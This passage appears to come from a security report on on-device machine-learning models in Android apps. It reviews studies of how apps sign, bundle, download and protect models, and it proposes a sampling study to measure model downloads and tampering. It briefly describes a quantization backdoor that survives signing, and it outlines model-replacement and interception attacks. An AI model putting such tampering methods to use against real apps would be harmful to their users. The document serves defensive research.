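Without help from a server, an app's check of its model is only as reliable as the app's own code. Someone who repackages the app can delete the check, just as they can delete a defence against repackaging, or replace the public key with their own. Someone with full control of the victim's phone doesn't need to change the app, since they can let the genuine model pass the check and then alter it in memory. A signature is much more effective against attackers on the network, on the delivery server or in another app, because they normally can't change the code that verifies it.

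The app's developer hasn't signed the models that users import, so the app depends on the publisher's signature or hash, if there is one, and on an up-to-date runtime. Checking that the file is valid GGUF may be unsafe if the app does it with the same flawed code that would load it.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the original model was sound. If a developer unknowingly signs a model with the quantization backdoor described earlier, the signature, hash, version and app identity are all correct, so every phone accepts it. Testing the 8-bit file before signing it gives the developer a better chance of noticing the backdoor, but only if a test input triggers it.

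## Why download and storage attacks are hard to study at scale

Few apps seem to check their models before loading them. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied 568 apps with on-device models and found three cases in which the app checked that the model had not been changed. Most of those models came inside the app package, where the package signature gives some protection. The check matters more for a downloaded model, but it is much harder to find out how many apps download a model, let alone how many check it.

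### What a package reveals without running the app

A program can look for a bundled model by unpacking the app and searching its files. In *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, Li, Dang and colleagues searched 7,259,232 Android apps from the research archive AndroZoo for words and file types associated with AI. With 96 searches running in parallel, this took about two months, or a little over a minute of computing per app. They found 56,682 apps that use AI, including some that only call a model on a server.

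To find a downloaded model, somebody has to install the app, run it and trigger the download. Sun and colleagues considered doing this for their whole collection of 46,753 apps and decided it wasn't practical. At two hours per app, the limit they set for extracting models, it would take 93,506 hours, or about 47 years of full-time work for one person. For *DeMistify*, by Ren, Zuo and colleagues, one person inspected, installed and ran 2,207 apps at about seven minutes each, or about 257 hours in total. But only two of the seven minutes were spent installing and running the app, and a download that waits until the phone is charging overnight won't start in that time.

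The alternative is to search the app's code for a download, which Sun and colleagues also found hard. The code can be as short as this:

```
data = fetch(address)
save(data, folder + name)

model = load(folder + name)
```

Nothing in the first two lines is specific to models, and an app could fetch a profile picture the same way. Researchers can search for the function names that libraries export, but a developer can write download code that doesn't export any. Developers also obfuscate their apps, so a function called "fetch" may end up with a name like "a". An app may also save the file in one part of the program and load it days later in another. A tool that follows data from function to function will lose track of the file unless it can detect that both parts use the same path.

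Model downloads are easier to detect with some frameworks than with others. Sun and colleagues found that Firebase and Core ML supported them directly. Three open frameworks, Paddle Lite, NCNN and MACE, didn't explicitly support them, though a developer could easily add the feature. The researchers couldn't tell whether the closed software from SenseTime and Face++ did. Searching apps for Firebase's download functions would therefore find some that download models, but it would miss those whose developers wrote their own download code.

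### Getting the download to start

Even when researchers run an app, they may never reach the feature that uses the model. Sun and colleagues tested 59 apps from Chinese stores and got the model to run in only 16. They often lacked the local bank account or phone number that an app required. Ren and colleagues failed with two apps because they didn't have the input each one needed, an electrocardiogram for one and road conditions for the other.

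Apps that researchers can't test leave a large gap in the results. Suppose they install 100 apps, get the feature to run in 30, and see 6 of those download a model. That is 20% of the tested apps, but the total among all 100 could be anything from 6, if none of the other 70 download a model, to 76, if they all do. It would be risky to assume that the untested apps resemble the tested ones, since apps with strict registration often handle money.

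Two people with the same app may also receive different models, as with Google Play's AI packs and xckevin's gradual releases, so testing on one phone reveals at most one version.

Results for downloaded models are also harder to repeat. A bundled model stays in an archived package for years, so another group can analyse the same file. But a developer can replace a model on a server overnight, or shut the server down, after which an old copy of the app may download nothing.

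Certificate pinning makes it harder for researchers to read an app's traffic. If they only need to know whether a model arrived, they can watch for new files on a phone they control. However, some apps won't run on a modified phone or when someone inserts code into them. If researchers remove those defences, they are no longer testing the app as its users run it.

The law also limits what researchers can test. They can usually experiment with their own phone on their own network, although app licences may restrict reverse engineering. The obvious way to find out whether strangers can overwrite a model in a developer's cloud storage bucket is to try it, but changing files on someone else's system without permission is a crime in many countries. Overwriting the model could also send a broken one to real users.

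Attacks through shared storage are also hard to study because the risk depends on which other apps are on the phone. Researchers can search app packages to count the apps that request a storage permission, but the packages don't show whether a particular user has installed one of them alongside an app that keeps its model in a shared folder. Models that users import are neither in the app package nor on the developer's server, so researchers would have to ask users which files they load and where they keep them, or observe them doing it.

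### The 109 apps with a library but no model

Sun and colleagues couldn't measure downloads directly, so they counted apps that contained a machine-learning library but no model. They found 109 (64 from Chinese stores and 45 from Google Play) and concluded that these apps must download their models.

The shares depend on whether the 109 apps are among the 1,468 with on-device models or in addition to them. The paper's definitions suggest that they are additional, because it describes the 1,468 as apps that have models deployed on the device. The encryption figures support this, since the paper classes 866 apps as having protected models and 602 as having unprotected ones, which accounts for all 1,468 without including any apps that lack a model.

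| | Model in the package | Library but no model | Share with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 178 | 45 | 45 of 223 (20.2%) |
| Chinese stores | 1,290 | 64 | 64 of 1,354 (4.7%) |
| Total | 1,468 | 109 | 109 of 1,577 (6.9%) |

On these figures, as many as one in five machine-learning apps on Google Play got their models from outside the package, over four times the share in the Chinese stores. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It may partly reflect the popularity of SenseTime's software in China, if developers usually received it with the models included.

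The method does catch some real downloads. Deng and colleagues examined an app whose package contained an empty model file called thin.tflite. When they ran the app, it fetched the model's contents from a server and used the model to extract features from pictures of faces. Sun and colleagues' tool ignores files of 8 KB or less, so it would have correctly counted this app among those with a library but no model.

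#### Apps that the count wrongly includes

An app can also have a library and no recognisable model for reasons unrelated to downloads. The library may not be a machine-learning library. Ren and colleagues reran Sun and colleagues' detector on 304 apps and checked the results by hand. The detector marked 152 apps as using machine learning, but the error rates they found imply that 23 of those didn't. One cause was that the detector searches for "rnn", the abbreviation for a type of neural network, and found it inside "PatternNode".

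Such mistakes matter more for the 109 than for the 1,468. To be among the 1,468, an app also needs a file that looks like a model, which should remove many of the accidental matches. Nothing similar removes them from the 109. It would take only one accidental match in every 430 or so of the 46,753 apps to produce all 109. (The error rate that Ren and colleagues measured can't be applied directly to the whole collection, because the detector had marked half of their sample as using machine learning.)

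Other apps contain a real library but never use it. Deng and colleagues note that some software kits come with special-purpose models the app may not need, and the same is presumably true of libraries. Still other apps have a model in the package, but as code rather than as a file. MACE can turn a model into C++ code, and Deng and colleagues found 16 models in native code that they couldn't extract. A search for model files in such an app would find only the library.

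Ren and colleagues also found machine-learning libraries but no local model in five of 50 popular apps on which their tool had failed. They don't report whether those five apps download a model.

#### Apps that it misses

The count leaves out every app that has a model in its package and downloads another. Any of the 1,468 could do this, for example by starting with a small bundled model and fetching a better one later. The count also leaves out apps that use a model supplied by Google Play services or the operating system, if they don't need a library of their own, and apps built on a framework the detector doesn't recognise. So the 109 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of apps that download models.

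Estimates of how many apps download their models depend heavily on how researchers recognise machine learning. AdvDroid, the tool built by Deng and colleagues, marked 5,573 of 62,583 apps as candidates and found models in 568. If the other 5,005 all downloaded their models, they would make up 8% of all the apps. The same reasoning gives 0.2% for Sun and colleagues' collection. Real differences between the collections are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and most of the 5,005 are probably apps that AdvDroid's first search matched by mistake or that contain unused software. Deng and colleagues looked for missed models in 100 apps that weren't candidates, but they don't report a similar check on the 5,005. They identified only four apps in their dataset that load models remotely.

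### Samples that start with a model file

The DeepPayload experiment excluded apps that only download their models, because Li and colleagues kept only TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite apps with a .pb or .tflite file in the package. They describe how an attacker could replace a model during a download or in external storage, but they considered these cases "hard to analyze at scale" and studied "the simple case" of a model in the package.

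Their success rate of 54 in 116 therefore applies only to apps that bundle a model. Suppose downloads were as common among the apps they were looking for as the table's 20.2% suggests. The full group would then have had about 145 apps, including 29 that only download their models. If every attack on those 29 failed, the overall success rate would be 54 of 145, or 37%. If an attacker could replace all 29 downloads, it would be 83 of 145, or 57%. The experiment can't show where in that range the true rate lies.

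Ren and colleagues similarly built their tool on the assumption that an app carries its model in its package. They say this is true of most apps but acknowledge that some fetch a model from a server the first time they run. They also dropped 696 of the 2,207 apps they identified, because the code was garbled, the app crashed or they couldn't find a relevant feature. An app that hadn't yet fetched its model could easily have seemed to lack the feature.

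The apps missing from the samples probably differ from those included. Developers have most reason to make an app download its model when the model is large or changes often, so samples of bundled models will contain too many small, stable ones. The largest model that Sun and colleagues describe extracting was 20 MB, less than a hundredth of the size of Gemma 4 E2B. Findings about how developers protected a 20 MB malware classifier in 2020 may be of little use for understanding how they deliver a language model now.

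### Presence, exposure and completed attacks

Studies of model downloads could measure presence, exposure or completed attacks. Presence, the simplest, means that an app downloads a model. Exposure means that an outsider could change the model on an ordinary phone. A completed attack means that the unmodified app loaded the changed model and produced the result the attacker wanted. The table shows which of these three things five large studies established, for models in general and for downloads.

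| Study | Apps searched | What it measured | What it found about downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Dang and colleagues | 7,259,232 | Presence of AI software | No separate count |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | Presence and encryption of models; completed copying from 18 apps | 109 possible cases |
| Deng and colleagues (AdvDroid) | 62,583 | Presence of models; misleading inputs that fooled 116 of 245 models | Four apps |
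| Ren and colleagues (DeMistify) | 427,471 | Completed reuse of models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps | Not covered |
| Li and colleagues (DeepPayload) | 43,507 | Completed replacement in 54 of 116 repackaged apps | Not covered |

The researchers carried out all the completed attacks in the table on their own copies of the apps or models, and all five studies covered only Android.

Research on other kinds of data comes closer to measuring exposure. Fahl and colleagues published interception figures, but an app with a faulty certificate check might not download a model, or might download it through other software that does the check correctly. Studies of apps that load program code over insecure channels have the same limitation, since an app may handle code and models differently. Makkaveev's work on external storage went as far as crashing apps, but it covers individual cases, so it isn't a measure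 of how common the weakness is.

#### Running the model without using the app

DeMistify could help with apps whose machine-learning feature is hard to reach. It uses program slicing, which picks out the parts of a program that affect a particular operation. The tool first analyses the text inside the app's libraries to find the ones that do machine learning. It then looks for the functions that the app's Java code uses to call those libraries, and groups the Java classes that call one another most often. Within the relevant group, it identifies the outermost functions, works out the order in which the app calls them and the values they need, and writes a script that calls them directly.

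The script can, for example, make an app detect a face in the researcher's own photograph without anyone opening the right screen or logging in. This worked in 1,250 of 1,511 apps. It worked in 88% of the apps with obfuscated code because the tool relies on how functions are connected rather than on their original names.

In principle, researchers could use the same method to call an app's download function. But DeMistify currently requires the model to be on the phone already, and it stops tracing a value that comes entirely from outside the app, such as from a server's reply. Researchers would have to extend it to trace from the model's path to the code that saved the file there. Even then, the server might not send the model to a user who hasn't logged in.

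#### Catching the model as it loads

AdvDroid can insert code where an app loads its model, run the app, and copy the decrypted model from memory. This should work equally well for bundled and downloaded models, because both have to pass through the runtime.

AdvDroid's results give little idea of how well memory extraction would work on downloaded models, because most of its 245 distinct models didn't come from memory. It took 177 unprotected models straight from app packages. It had to extract another 27 from running apps, and could test the remaining 41 only inside their apps. AdvDroid extracted models from 13 of the 70 apps that used encryption or obfuscation.

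The attack Deng and colleagues tested is also different. Their attacker can send the victim a misleading picture but can't change anything on the victim's phone. The 116 successes therefore show how easily an attacker can fool the models, but they don't show whether anyone could replace them.

### A study that could be done

Researchers could learn a lot about downloads without running tens of thousands of apps, by dividing a collection into groups and testing a random sample of each. One group would contain apps with a model in the package, another would contain apps with a library but no model, and a third would contain everything else. If group g has N_g apps and a share p_g of them download a model, then

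number of apps that download a model = Σ N_g · p_g

With Sun and colleagues' figures for Google Play, the groups would have 178, 45 and 12,488 apps. The first two are small enough to test completely. Suppose the researchers find 18 downloads in the first group and 27 in the second, then test a random sample of 200 apps from the third and find none. When a random sample of n apps contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Here that is 1.5%, or 187 of the 12,488 apps, about four times the 45 found in the first two groups.

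So the sample from the third group should focus on apps that are more likely to download a model, such as those that offer translation or face recognition, or that grow much larger in the week after installation. Old versions could also help, since AndroZoo keeps several versions of many apps. If a model disappears from the package in a later version while its library stays, the developer has probably moved the model to a server.

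At two hours each, testing these 423 apps would take one person 846 hours, or about 21 weeks. The researchers would install the apps on phones they fully control, register accounts where possible, and leave the phones charging on Wi-Fi for several nights. They would record each new file and the path of every model that a runtime loads. Any file that arrives from the network and is later opened by the runtime as a model is a downloaded model, whatever its name.

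To measure exposure, researchers would need a second, ordinary phone with the unmodified app. On their own Wi-Fi network, they would check whether the model or its manifest travels over plain HTTP, and whether the app accepts a certificate it should reject. If they had found a model in shared storage on the first phone, they could install a small test app with common permissions on the second and see whether it can overwrite the file.

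If the app fails one of these tests, the researchers can try a complete attack with a harmless change, such as a model that swaps the labels for cats and dogs. The attack succeeds if the genuine app then labels a cat as a dog. If the attack fails, the app may have a check that the researchers missed.

Researchers can also test what would happen if someone took over the developer's server, without touching the real server. They set up a stand-in server with an altered model and make their own phone accept its certificate. This is fair because an intruder on the real server would be using the developer's valid certificate, though it would invalidate a test of a network attacker. The test shows whether the app itself would reject the altered model, but not how easily someone could break into the server.

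The researchers should also write a few test apps that download models in different ways and mix them in with the rest. If the equipment misses three out of ten of these, it has probably missed some real downloads too. For every real app, they would need to report whether the machine-learning feature ever ran, so that readers don't mistake an untested app for one that doesn't download a model.
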